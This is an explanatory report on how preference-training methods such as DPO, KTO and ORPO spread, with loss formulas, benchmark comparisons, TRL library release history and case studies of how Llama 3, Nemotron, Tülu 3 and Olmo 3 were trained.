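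These errors would matter less when comparing two methods over the same months, provided both had tags and their users were about equally likely to publish. For instance, a large gap between DPO and ORPO in mid-2024 would probably be real. But a modest rise in DPO between late 2023 and early 2024 could come entirely from the changes in tagging.

### Whether support follows demand

If maintainers add the methods that users already want, widely used methods will have trainers even if the trainers did nothing to spread them. The date when a library first includes a method is therefore better evidence of the trainer's effect than the method's current tier, but projects differ in how long they wait before adding one. Hugging Face writes that TRL would become irrelevant within months if it refused immature methods, so its maintainers often add one before many people use it. They did so with DPO,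 whose trainer came out in the summer of 2023. Hugging Face published a tutorial on training Llama 2 with DPO on 8 August, more than two months before Zephyr, so Zephyr's success cannot have been the reason for either the trainer or the tutorial.

Axolotl's developers added DPO only after TRL had a DPO trainer, and probably after Zephyr had shown what DPO could do. They added GRPO about a year after the GRPO paper but only weeks after the release of DeepSeek-R1. In both cases, demand more likely led to support than the reverse. Axolotl may have brought DPO to many more people, but it probably did not start DPO's rise.

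Adding a feature to a library does not guarantee that people will use it, either. TRL's maintainers once added a common interface for "judges", programs that evaluate a model's answers. It remained in the library, but Hugging Face says it was "never really used" because it did not match how people evaluated models.

The order of events doesn't rule out a common cause, since the simplicity that attracted users to DPO also made its trainer easier to write. If so, DPO might have become popular without TRL, through its inventors' code or a trainer in another library, though perhaps more slowly and among fewer people.

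## KTO and ORPO: early library support and what followed

KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) and ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization) are a more direct test of the effect of library support than SLiC-HF and RRHF, because TRL had a trainer for each within about two months of its paper. Both also had practical advantages over DPO, since KTO doesn't need preference pairs and ORPO needs neither a reference model nor a separate SFT stage. DPO still remained the default. In 2026 Hugging Face moved KTO into TRL's stable tier and left ORPO in the experimental one.

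### Learning from single answers

KTO trains on single answers, each labeled good or bad. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes such labels as more abundant, cheaper and faster to collect than preferences. A product's users rarely see two answers side by side, but many already click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

This convenience alone attracted users. Clay (2024), in *KTOTrainer(Kahneman-Tversky Optimization Trainer)筆記*, tried KTO because its data was much easier to prepare than DPO's, and put off reading the paper in detail.

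Developers who already have preference pairs can split each one into a good answer and a bad one for KTO, and TRL's KTO trainer does this automatically. The split is crude because a rejected answer may be good but worse than its partner. Ethayarajh and colleagues call it naive to assume that preferred answers are good and rejected ones bad, but they made that assumption in most of their experiments.

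The method's name comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In their prospect theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, and usually feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size. KTO borrows the reference point and the separate treatment of gains and losses. For each answer y to a prompt x, the program computes

r = log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

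loss for a good answer = λ_D · (1 − σ(β · (r − z₀)))

loss for a bad answer = λ_U · (1 − σ(β · (z₀ − r)))

Here r is the same shift from the reference model that appears in DPO's loss, z₀ is the reference point, and λ_D and λ_U are the weights for desirable and undesirable answers. Training averages this loss over all the answers.

At the start of training, r and z₀ are both zero, so with weights of 1 every answer has a loss of 0.50. Suppose β is 0.1 and training raises a good answer's log-probability by 3. Its loss drops to 0.43 if z₀ is still zero, but remains 0.50 if z₀ has also risen to 3.

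The reference point, z₀, therefore discourages the policy from making answers more likely indiscriminately. In principle, z₀ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, but measuring that would require generating text. The program instead pairs each prompt with the answer to a different prompt in the same batch, averages the shifts for these mismatched pairs, and replaces a negative average with zero. This estimate is biased and requires an extra pass through the model. KTO also keeps a reference model in memory, as DPO does, so it reduces the work of preparing data without reducing computation.

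KTO scores each answer separately, so it penalizes a drop in the chosen answer's probability. This partly addresses a weakness of DPO, whose loss can improve despite such a drop. In the DPO section's second example, DPO's loss improved when the chosen answer's log-probability fell by 5 and the rejected answer's by 12. Under KTO, with z₀ at zero, the chosen answer's loss would rise from 0.50 to 0.62. But the rejected answer's loss would fall to 0.23, so the average loss would still improve, and training could still make the chosen answer less likely.

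The two weights, λ_D for good answers and λ_U for bad ones, compensate for unequal numbers of each. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping the ratio of λ_D times the number of good answers to λ_U times the number of bad answers between 1 and 1.5. With ten bad answers for every good one and λ_U at 1, λ_D should be between 10 and 15. They suggest a lower ratio for tasks such as preventing toxic text, where avoiding bad answers matters more than producing excellent ones.

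### Noisy labels

KTO and DPO also respond differently to examples that the policy gets badly wrong. In DPO, such a pair has nearly the maximum effect on the weights. In KTO, an example's effect is greatest near the reference point and shrinks with distance from it in either direction. If β · (r − z₀) is −5 for an answer labelled good, the example has about 3% of the effect it would have at zero.

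This helps when someone mislabels a bad answer as good, which is likely to happen often with button clicks, but it hurts when the label is right and the example is difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge this risk of underfitting and suggest a lower β and more passes over the data.

The KTO paper also proves a result about disagreement between raters. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A to answer B, and β is 0.1. The best DPO policy multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A rather than B by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the reference model wrote B 100 times as often as A, that policy would still favor B, the minority's choice. With equal weights, a KTO update always makes A more likely relative to B. The DPO outcome is still correct under the RLHF objective, which is meant to keep the policy close to the reference model.

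### KTO's results by model size

The idea that good-or-bad labels might be enough came from a preliminary experiment. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained models with an offline version of PPO, giving every chosen answer a reward of +1 and every rejected answer −1. The method matched DPO on every model except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters, but it was sensitive to its settings.

The main comparison used seven models trained on a mixture of three public preference datasets. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with the answers in the data that would have been used as SFT targets.

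| Models | After SFT | Without SFT |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1.4 to 12 billion parameters | KTO and DPO about equal | No significant difference |
| Llama, 7 billion | About equal | KTO significantly better |
| Llama, 13 billion | About equal | KTO better, but not significantly |
| Llama, 30 billion | About equal | KTO significantly better |

KTO's clearest wins over DPO are in the last column, where models were trained without SFT. Developers already knew to avoid this with DPO, since Tunstall and colleagues had found in 2023 that it failed without SFT. In the KTO experiments, DPO models trained this way rambled and invented whole conversations, while KTO kept answers at roughly their original length. At 13 and 30 billion parameters, KTO did about as well without SFT as with it.

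The ties after SFT are less informative for the smaller models. In the preliminary experiments, the preference methods gave models of up to 7 billion parameters almost no gain over SFT alone, which left little room for KTO and DPO to differ. These runs also used DPO's default learning rate for all methods. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at two to ten times that rate, so the shared rate, if anything, favored DPO.

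Another experiment trained Zephyr's SFT model for one pass on UltraFeedback. The tests covered school mathematics (GSM8K), varied reasoning tasks (BBH), general knowledge (MMLU) and coding (HumanEval).

| Training after SFT | GSM8K | BBH | MMLU | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0 | 46.3 | 57.2 | 30.1 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 58.2 | 30.1 |
| ORPO | 36.5 | 47.5 | 57.1 | 29.5 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 58.6 | 30.9 |
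| KTO, one answer from each pair | 50.0 | 49.9 | 58.0 | 30.7 |

The paper's most striking result is KTO's 13.5-point gain over DPO in mathematics. The gain was fairly robust, since KTO's score stayed at 43 or above as the team varied β and λ_D. KTO's reasoning results were less stable, and one choice of λ_D reduced its BBH score to 30.5, far below DPO's. The ORPO row is an unfavorable test of that method because it applies ORPO after SFT, the step ORPO was designed to replace.

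The last row addresses the possible objection that KTO works on single answers only because they originally came from pairs. The team also discarded up to 90% of the good answers when training the 7-billion-parameter Llama, and KTO still outperformed DPO trained on all the pairs. In a test with Mistral 7B and OpenAssistant, a dataset of human-written conversations, KTO with one answer per prompt won 63.1% of comparisons and DPO won 60.0%. Each figure has a margin of error of nearly four points, so the test shows that KTO kept up with DPO on 72% less data but doesn't show that it was better.

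### Bug fixes and advice in TRL

TRL 0.7.5 included KTO as a loss option in the DPO trainer around the end of 2023, before the KTO paper came out in February 2024. The DPO trainer takes pairs of answers, so this version lost KTO's main advantage, which is that it can learn from single answers. Version 0.8.0 added a separate trainer for single answers in spring 2024, again contributed by Kashif Rasul.

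The first version of that trainer had several faults. Hugging Face's notes for 0.8.0 list the trainer along with four corrections by Kawin Ethayarajh, the paper's lead author. One fixed tokenization, the splitting of text into tokens, and another fixed invalid numbers in the training metrics. The other two are titled "fix bugs in KTO implementation" and "fix various bugs".

Two releases later, Ethayarajh and another contributor fixed errors in interleaving and reporting and a bug that made runs hang. Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes* also lists corrections to the example script, which got new hyperparameters and a better model and dataset. Version 0.8.4 included KTO fixes that Hugging Face's *This patch release includes important fixes for the CLI* describes as important. Later versions made smaller fixes, including one for empty prompts listed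 in Hugging Face's *Major and breaking changes*.

If a developer tried KTO in early 2024 and got a poor model, the cause may therefore have been the program more than the method. Tokenization errors are particularly misleading because training can continue normally on slightly wrong text. People who installed the packaged 0.8.0 release had Ethayarajh's first four corrections, but those who had installed TRL from its repository a few weeks earlier might not have. Axolotl added KTO in about May, so its users probably avoided most of the early problems.

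The first release of the DPO trainer had also needed fixes, but developers who tried DPO in mid-2023 had no easier method to return to. A developer whose KTO run failed in 2024 could go back to DPO, which by then had a working trainer and settings that several teams had used successfully.

Conflicting advice about settings was another obstacle. An early example in Hugging Face's KTO documentation used a learning rate of 5e-7. The published paper recommends starting at 5e-6, ten times higher, because KTO's rewards tend to be smaller than DPO's. The recommendations still differed in 2026, when Hugging Face advised a rate of at most 1e-6 for most models with β at 0.1.

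A batch size that is too small can also harm a KTO run without obvious signs. Hugging Face recommends at least four examples per step, however large the effective batch, because the estimate of the reference point is otherwise poor. Developers often reduce the number per step to save memory, which is usually harmless with DPO but could easily cause trouble for someone switching to KTO.

### Preference training inside SFT

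ORPO changes a different part of the procedure to address a problem in SFT. When Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) trained a small model only on the chosen answers from Anthropic's dialogue data, the rejected answers became more likely too. SFT teaches the general style of a dialogue, which good and bad answers share, and its loss has no term that makes bad answers less likely.

Their remedy was to add such a term to SFT. ORPO uses P(y), the policy's average probability per token for an answer (strictly the geometric mean, which comes from averaging the logarithms), and converts it into odds:

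odds(y) = P(y) / (1 − P(y))

loss = −log P(chosen) − λ · log σ( log( odds(chosen) / odds(rejected) ) )

The first part is ordinary SFT on the chosen answer, and the second is the preference loss, weighted by λ. Suppose the average probability is 0.4 for the chosen answer and 0.2 for the rejected one. Their odds are 0.67 and 0.25, so the odds ratio is 2.67 and the preference loss is 0.32. The table shows the effect of changing either probability, with λ at 0.1, the value Hong and colleagues used for Mistral 7B.

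| | Start | Rejected answer less likely | Chosen answer more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| P(chosen) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| P(rejected) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Odds ratio | 2.67 | 6.00 | 4.00 |
| Preference loss | 0.32 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| SFT loss | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| Total loss | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.72 |

Halving the rejected answer's probability hardly changes the total loss, while a modest rise in the chosen answer's probability reduces it by almost a quarter. ORPO is mostly SFT with a mild penalty, as Hong and colleagues intended. They chose odds because a plain ratio of probabilities would penalize the rejected answer more strongly, which they argue is risky while the model is still learning the basic format of an answer. In this example, the plain ratio is 2 and the preference loss would be 0.41.

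ORPO's design closely resembles that of RRHF, which also combined SFT on the best answer with a ranking term based on average probability per token. Both methods train with one model in memory. By the count used for PPO and DPO, ORPO needs 70 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 84 GB for DPO. ORPO also needs only two forward passes per pair, while DPO needs four. DPO users can get much of these savings by computing the reference model's probabilities in advance, so ORPO's more distinctive advantage is that it doesn't need a separate SFT stage.

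Merging the two stages lets a developer with a pretrained base model and a set of preference pairs train a chatbot in one stage, but it saves little for a developer who has already trained or downloaded a good SFT model.

### ORPO's results

Hong and colleagues trained three base models on UltraFeedback alone and tested them on two versions of AlpacaEval. The second is harder because it compares each answer with one from GPT-4.

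| Model | AlpacaEval 1 | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion), SFT | 48.4% | 0.1% |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.6% | 0.8% |
| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.8% | 6.4% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, trained by Meta with RLHF | 71.3% | 5.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 81.3% | 9.4% |
| Zephyr-7B-β (Mistral 7B, SFT then DPO) | 90.6% | 11.0% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 87.9% | 11.3% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO on cleaned data | 91.4% | 12.2% |

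The Mistral rows are the most useful for a developer choosing a method in 2024. The better ORPO model scored slightly higher than Zephyr, but by less than the margin of error on both tests. On MT-Bench, it scored 7.32 and Zephyr scored 7.34. ORPO used a single pass over one dataset, while Zephyr needed a separate SFT dataset and three passes of DPO. This is good evidence that ORPO needed less training to reach similar scores, but it gives little reason to think ORPO produced better chatbots.

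The gap on Phi-2 is much larger, but the DPO baseline looks weak. When Hong and colleagues applied the same SFT and DPO procedure to Llama 2 7B, the model's output was too poor to evaluate. They present this as support for ORPO, but Ivison and colleagues had already reached 85.1% on AlpacaEval, above ORPO's 81.3%, by applying SFT and DPO to the same base model with more varied SFT data. The failed baseline shows that UltraFeedback's chosen answers made poor SFT data for DPO, but it is weak evidence of how well DPO works with a good recipe.

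The most controlled comparison used smaller models. Hong and colleagues trained three sizes of OPT, an older family of models from Meta, with SFT, PPO, DPO and ORPO, and ran PPO and DPO through TRL. A reward model with 1.3 billion parameters then picked the better answer. ORPO beat PPO at least 65% of the time at every size. Its record against DPO was mixed:

| Model size | ORPO's win rate against DPO, Anthropic dialogues | ORPO's win rate against DPO, UltraFeedback |
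|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 41.7% | 48.8% |
| 350 million | 49.4% | 50.5% |
| 1.3 billion | 70.9% | 57.8% |

The upward trend that Hong and colleagues emphasize rests on three small models and one automatic judge, and the experiment does not show that it would continue. They did not test ORPO above 7 billion parameters, and left larger models and comparisons with more methods to future work. They also found that an ORPO model's answers to the same prompt resembled one another more than a DPO model's did.

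### ORPO's trainer, models and tutorials

TRL 0.8.2 added an ORPO trainer in April 2024, weeks after the ORPO paper. The evidence for ORPO then came from its inventors, as it had for KTO when the first KTO trainer appeared. Some results in the published KTO paper, such as its comparison with ORPO, must be later than that trainer. Independent comparisons of both methods came afterwards, so they cannot explain why Hugging Face added the trainers.

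Hong and colleagues released their ORPO code and both Mistral models. In April 2024, Hugging Face, the data company Argilla and KAIST, the university where ORPO's inventors worked, released Zephyr 141B. They had used ORPO to train Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B on about 7,000 preference pairs. Zephyr 141B has 20 times as many parameters as the largest model in the paper, so training it showed that ORPO could run at that scale, which the paper had left open. The release did not show whether ORPO was the better choice, because there was no DPO version trained on the same data.

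The tutorials that followed relied on the library. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* explains ORPO and directs readers who want to try it to TRL's trainer. Diehl's *Fine-tuning with ORPO and Unsloth* gives complete code that combines the same trainer with Unsloth's memory savings. Diehl notes that the copy of UltraFeedback it uses needs no preparation, because TRL already supports its format. The code sets a learning rate of 8e-6 and a weight of 0.1 on the preference loss, the same weight as in the ORPO paper's Mistral runs.

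KTO received less of this help from at least one popular course on language models. When a reader of the course asked on GitHub for an article about KTO, the reply called the method "super interesting" but said there had been no time to explore it seriously.

By mid-2024, ORPO was simple and had a maintained trainer, a working recipe and favorable published results. DPO had met roughly the same conditions by the end of 2023, yet ORPO did not replace it. One difference is that ORPO offered a much smaller improvement over its main rival. It removed DPO's second frozen model and separate SFT stage, whereas DPO had removed PPO's reward model, value model and text generation during training. Developers also had to weigh ORPO's improvement against the effort of finding new settings.

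### Where people used KTO

Some later research used KTO in areas where single labels are convenient. *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* (2024) adapted KTO's loss to image-generation models two months after the KTO paper. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on KTO to make reasoning models more factual. It cites KTO's separate treatment of good and bad examples and its tolerance of unequal numbers of each.

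Named models are easier to find for other methods than for KTO. Hugging Face's README for TRL 1.11.0 mentions Llama 3 "and many other models" in its entry for the DPO trainer, and DeepSeek-R1 in its entry for the GRPO trainer. The KTO entry describes the kind of feedback the trainer accepts and mentions no model. The documentation does link to a small demonstration model, Qwen2-0.5B-KTO, which took about 30 minutes to train on eight H100 GPUs.

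Public models probably understate KTO's use by more than they understate ORPO's. The developers with the most thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, which KTO can train on, are companies with products, and they have little reason to publish their models or methods. ORPO appeals to people starting from an open base model and a public dataset.

### Hugging Face's choice between them

KTO's main trainer had been available for well over a year before Hugging Face moved it to the experimental part of TRL. Hugging Face's *Releases* lists the change among similar moves before version 1.0. ORPO's trainer was also in the experimental part at version 1.0, and Hugging Face used an import of it as the example of experimental code in the announcement.

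From then on, Hugging Face treated the two differently. In the announcement, it named KTO, but not ORPO, among the next candidates for the stable tier. KTO's promotion depended on whether the maintainers could reduce the differences between its code and the other trainers', and whether interest justified the upkeep. By version 1.2, Hugging Face's documentation described KTO's return to the stable tier as "a high-priority task" that depended on refactoring.

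Albert Villanova del Moral carried out the refactoring. Hugging Face's *Examples* still imported KTO from the experimental module at version 1.7.0. By version 1.11.0, KTO was in the main package and had its own typed command, `trl kto`, so it was promoted between those releases, in mid-2026. Hugging Face's trainer list still marked ORPO as experimental after KTO's promotion.

The documented reasons for promoting KTO are therefore the effort needed to maintain it and the level of interest in it, in line with TRL's general rule. Hugging Face did not cite KTO's benchmark results or publish usage figures for KTO or ORPO.

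ORPO most likely stayed behind because it overlaps with DPO, though this is an inference. Both train on preference pairs, so a developer who can use ORPO can nearly always use DPO. KTO accepts single labels, which DPO cannot use, and without it the stable tier would have had no preference trainer for such data. The KTO trainer can also run related methods. At version 1.7.0, Hugging Face's example for BCO, another single-label method, used the KTO trainer with a different loss.

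ORPO may also have lost appeal because capable instruction-trained models are now easy to download. Hugging Face's own KTO examples start from Qwen models of this kind. A developer who does the same can skip SFT, and so has less reason to use a method that merges SFT with preference training.

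## Llama 3, Tülu 3 and other models whose makers could have used PPO

Companies such as Meta, NVIDIA and Alibaba have engineers who can write their own training programs and enough GPUs to run PPO, so a convenient library alone would have given them little reason to use DPO. They still used it, often with a modified loss and sometimes together with online training.

### Llama 3

Meta had trained Llama 2 Chat with RLHF, but it switched to DPO for Llama 3, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) says that Meta also explored online methods such as PPO, but found that DPO "required less compute for large-scale models and performed better". The advantage was greatest on tests like IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions such as a word limit. Meta gave no PPO scores or settings with this claim, so outsiders cannot tell how large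 the difference was or how carefully the company had tuned PPO.

The claim about compute is easy to believe. By the count used earlier for 7-billion-parameter models, PPO with four 405-billion-parameter models would need about 9.7 terabytes of GPU memory, enough to fill 122 GPUs of 80 GB each. DPO would need about 4.9 terabytes, or 61 GPUs. These figures exclude gradients and text generation.

Meta still trained a reward model when it used DPO. The company repeated its whole procedure six times. In each round, it typically generated 10 to 30 answers to a prompt, used the reward model to pick the best one, and used the winners for SFT. It then ran DPO, mostly on the newest human comparisons between answers from recent Llama 3 models. Meta therefore kept the reward model and the large-scale text generation that DPO is supposed to make unnecessary, but it avoided the value model and having to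 generate text in the middle of a training run.

Meta also changed the DPO loss in two ways. First, it left out formatting tokens, such as the marker that ends a turn. These tokens appear in both chosen and rejected answers, so DPO trains the model to make the same token more likely in one and less likely in the other. Meta suspected that this conflict made some models repeat themselves at the end of an answer or stop abruptly. Second, it added an SFT term on the chosen answer, with a weight of 0.2, partly to stop that answer from becoming less likely.

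The example from the DPO section gives a rough idea of how strong the SFT term is. There, the loss was 0.40 when the chosen answer became less likely and 0.47 in the other case. If the answer has 30 tokens and the SFT term averages over them, adding it raises the losses to 0.74 and 0.75, so the loss in the undesirable case is still lower, but only slightly.

### Nemotron-4 340B

NVIDIA had described the same weakness a month earlier, in *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024). During DPO, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell steadily, even when the chosen one was good. Long runs overfitted, and a higher score on one test, such as MT-Bench, usually came with a lower score on another. Like Meta, NVIDIA added an SFT term on the chosen answer. Lambert predicted in Interconnects in November 2023 that practitioners would regularize DPO by adding terms to its loss, and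 within eight months both companies had published such changes.

NVIDIA then went further and followed DPO with three rounds of a new method, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO). DPO knows only which answer won, so it keeps pushing two answers apart even if they are almost equally good. RPO uses the reward model's scores to decide how far apart they should be:

a = β · log( π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen) ) − β · log( π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected) )

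b = r(chosen) − r(rejected)

loss = σ(b) · log( σ(b) / σ(a) ) + (1 − σ(b)) · log( (1 − σ(b)) / (1 − σ(a)) )

Here a is the gap between the policy's implicit rewards, and b is the gap between the reward model's scores. If the scores are 2.0 and 1.8, b is 0.2. RPO's loss is zero when a is also 0.2 and rises to 0.34 if a grows to 2.0. DPO's loss falls from 0.60 to 0.13 over the same change, so DPO would favor the larger gap.

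NVIDIA published scores for each stage:

| Test | After SFT | After DPO | After three rounds of RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.22 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 87.9 | 88.5 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval (coding) | 66.5 | 67.1 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 79.9 |

DPO barely changed NVIDIA's model, and nearly all the improvement came with RPO. The new loss may not explain all of the gain, because the RPO rounds also used 300,000 preference pairs, while DPO had used 160,000. NVIDIA already had a strong reward model, which PPO would also have needed, but in its account of this stage it reports no PPO run and doesn't say why it preferred offline training.

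### Tülu 3's comparison of PPO, DPO and SimPO

The Allen Institute for AI published far more detail about its choice. In *Tulu 3*, it took an early SFT checkpoint, trained it on UltraFeedback with several methods, and averaged the results over its set of tests. One of the methods was SimPO, which scores an answer by its average log-probability per token and requires a minimum gap between the two answers, so it needs no reference model. Another was a version of DPO that divides each answer's shift from the reference model by the answer's length:

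loss = −log σ( β · shift(chosen) / tokens(chosen) − β · shift(rejected) / tokens(rejected) )

Dividing each answer's change in log-probability by its length in tokens should reduce the bias towards long answers that is common in preference data. It also requires a much larger β. If the chosen answer's log-probability has risen by 3 over 30 tokens and the rejected answer's has fallen by 2 over 40, the per-token changes are 0.1 and −0.05, a difference of only 0.15. With β at 5, the value the team finally used, the loss is 0.39.

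| Method | Settings tried | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| SFT checkpoint, no preference training | | 55.7 |
| SimPO | 2 | 51.8 and 52.9 |
| Standard DPO | 1 | 55.2 |
| PPO | 2 | 54.5 and 55.5 |
| Length-normalized DPO | 6 | 46.8 to 57.3 |

Only length-normalized DPO improved on the starting checkpoint, and the team chose it for that reason. But the team ran it six times and PPO only twice, and its runs averaged 54.1, while PPO's averaged 55.0. The winning run differed from one that scored 53.4 only in making one pass over the data instead of three, and the team tried standard DPO only with three passes. The results show that a well-chosen version of DPO could beat a lightly tuned PPO, but they are weaker evidence about which method is better with equal effort.

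The team returned to the question later in development. It trained one reward model on a DPO dataset, did not try to improve it, and ran PPO on the same prompts with several values of β. PPO's average score was slightly lower than DPO's. The difference in machine time was larger, with PPO taking about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, a ratio of 14 to 1. The team acknowledged that more tuning might well have raised PPO's score, and called DPO "more economical". It then used PPO for a later stage of training on problems with checkable answers, so it evidently had a working PPO program.

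### Answers from the model in training

An offline dataset can contain rejected answers that the model being trained would almost never write. Making such an answer even less likely does little to change the model's behavior. Several of these developers therefore used on-policy data, sampling some or all of the answers from the model itself or a recent version of it.

*Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) describes how Alibaba built about 150,000 preference pairs for Qwen2.5. The company had its SFT model answer new questions in areas such as mathematics, coding and logic, then checked the answers by running code or comparing them with known solutions. Answers that passed became the chosen ones in the pairs, and answers that failed became the rejected ones.

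For Tülu 3, the Allen Institute mixed the two kinds of data, starting with 96,911 pairs written by other models and 19,444 pairs in which one answer came from Tülu's own SFT model. GPT-4o rated the answers, much as GPT-4 had done for UltraFeedback. On the same prompts, DPO gave better average results when the data included some of the model's own answers. More prompts helped too, but more pairs for the same prompts did not. Expanding UltraFeedback from 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by recombining its existing answers left the average score about the same.

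NVIDIA, by contrast, trained Nemotron on pairs that the policy had not written, and gave this as one reason for adding the SFT term.

On-policy data makes DPO less convenient, because a developer has to generate and judge new answers for every new model instead of downloading a dataset. But the generation still happens before training, so it can run on separate machines and the developer can inspect the results.

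### Delta learning

In 2025 some developers adopted a cheaper recipe in which a strong model writes the chosen answer and a much weaker model writes the rejected one. The recipe needs no answers from the model being trained, and it needs no judge because the developer assumes that the strong model's answer is better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that the difference in quality within a pair matters more than the quality of either answer. Its main test applied DPO to Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter SFT model. When a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen answers, the resulting model scored 0.4 points higher on average than the official Tülu 3 DPO model, whose training data had required much stronger models.

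The makers of SmolLM3 and Olmo 3 both took the chosen answers from Qwen3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B. Lambert writes that they arrived at this pairing independently. SmolLM3 comes from Hugging Face, which maintains TRL, so it is poor evidence of what developers do without a library. The Allen Institute, which made Olmo 3, writes in *Olmo 3* (2025) that SmolLM3's training used SFT and DPO but no reinforcement learning.

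The Allen Institute had a practical reason for using two fixed models. It was training a reasoning model, which writes out long chains of thought before answering, and too few open models of this kind existed to supply a varied pool of answers. An experiment with a 7-billion-parameter version shows what the weak answers contributed:

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| SFT | 70.3 |
| SFT, then more SFT on Qwen3 32B's answers | 64.5 |
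| SFT, then DPO with Qwen3 32B's answers chosen over Qwen3 0.6B's | 72.9 |

Training the model to imitate the strong model's answers lowered every score, while training it to prefer those answers to bad ones raised the average. Zephyr's developers had seen a similar pattern in 2023 with UltraFeedback. DPO also helped the reinforcement learning that followed. In single runs, the average was 71.9 with SFT and reinforcement learning alone, and 74.1 with DPO added between them.

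When the Allen Institute prepared data for the version of Olmo 3 without long reasoning, it updated its older procedure with a better judge and newer models, and the trained model got worse. The team suspected that most of the newer models wrote such good answers that the two answers in a pair hardly differed. It then made sure that every prompt had some answers from weak models and always used the worst answer as the rejected one, whereas Zephyr's developers had picked the rejected answer at random.

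Delta learning has since had a less favorable test. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, point out that two fixed models differ in style as well as quality. Take any feature of style, such as bullet points, and let p be the share of a model's answers that contain it. If the two models write independently, someone who looked only at that feature could identify the chosen answer with an accuracy of

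1/2 + 1/2 · | p(strong model) − p(weak model) |

If the strong model uses bullet points in 80% of its answers and the weak one in 30%, a classifier that sees only whether an answer has bullet points can identify which model wrote it 75% of the time, given equal numbers of answers from each. DPO can then reduce its loss by teaching the policy to use bullet points. A larger dataset from the same two models would have the same flaw.

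When Curci and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on its original data, in which a judge rated answers from many models, its average score rose by 4.8 points. With the same prompts but answers from fixed pairs of models, the average change was −0.1 points. Using answers from more models, still without a judge, recovered part of the difference for most of the models they tested. Their models were older and mostly smaller than Olmo 3. They also trained for a fixed 1,000 steps, whereas the Allen Institute found that stopping early was important. Either difference might explain why the recipe worked only for the Allen Institute. For the version of Olmo 3 without long reasoning, the Allen Institute combined delta pairs with judged ones and found that both helped.

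### Developers that kept online training

In November 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that he knew of no commercial API model trained with DPO. Many experts he had spoken to saw a fundamental problem with the method because it learns the reward and the policy together from the same fixed answers. PPO can use a reward model that developers have trained to judge a wide range of text. Lambert estimated that collecting enough data for such a model would cost millions of dollars, which large companies could afford but open developers could not.

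Alibaba used both DPO and reinforcement learning for Qwen2.5. It used DPO for skills such as mathematics, where it could check answers but a reward model was unreliable. It then used GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, for the kind of preferences DPO was designed to learn, such as helpfulness, conciseness and harmlessness. A reward model scored eight new answers to each question.

The Allen Institute also kept a smaller amount of online preference training. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning stage included open-ended chat prompts, with another language model scoring the answers. In the 32-billion-parameter version without long reasoning, DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 score from 42.2 to 69.7. Reinforcement learning then lowered it to 59.8 but improved mathematics and coding.

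Other developers used online DPO, in which the model writes new answers during training. For Ministral 3, the French company Mistral scored these answers with a reward model and applied DPO's loss to the results. According to *Ministral 3* (2026), this stage came after reinforcement learning and was meant to improve the model's conversation and bring it closer to users' preferences. For the 70-billion-parameter version of Apertus 1.5, a Swiss open model, developers followed reinforcement learning with offline DPO on 245,898 pairs and then online DPO. The online stage reused the prompts from one of Olmo 3's preference datasets but discarded the answers, according to *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

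Online DPO lacks much of what made the original method easy, because it uses a reward model and must generate text throughout the run. By the earlier count, a reward model as large as the policy adds 14 GB to a 7-billion-parameter run. Developers who use online DPO are choosing it for its loss, since it doesn't let them avoid reward models or text generation.

### Less code, less compute or less tuning

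According to Lambert's book, DPO made it easier to experiment because it uses less compute, is simpler to program and is easier to get working. A method can have one of these advantages without the others, and the developers in this section did not value them equally.

Having less code to write seems to have mattered least, since the Tülu 3 and Qwen2.5 teams had working programs for online reinforcement learning and used them in the same projects as DPO. Still, TRL influenced at least one team that did not depend on its trainer. *Tulu 3* calls the code from TRL and from DPO's inventors the "canonical implementation". To save memory, the team changed it to compute the reference model's probabilities in advance and to process the chosen and rejected answers separately.

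Lower compute is the reason developers gave most clearly for choosing DPO. Meta cited it, the Allen Institute measured it, and Curci and colleagues listed it in 2026 among the reasons DPO remained relevant. Reinforcement learning, the alternative, occupied 28 eight-GPU machines for Olmo 3's 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, and 20 of them only generated text.

The evidence that DPO needs less tuning is mixed. Tülu 2's developers copied Zephyr's settings and succeeded at once, but Tülu 3's length-normalized runs varied by more than ten points. The best learning rate for Tülu 3's 70-billion-parameter model also depended on the dataset. A rate of 5e-7 gave the best average on one mixture, 72.7, but on another it gave 71.1 while 2e-7 gave 74.4. NVIDIA had to search over the learning rate, β and the weight of its SFT term.

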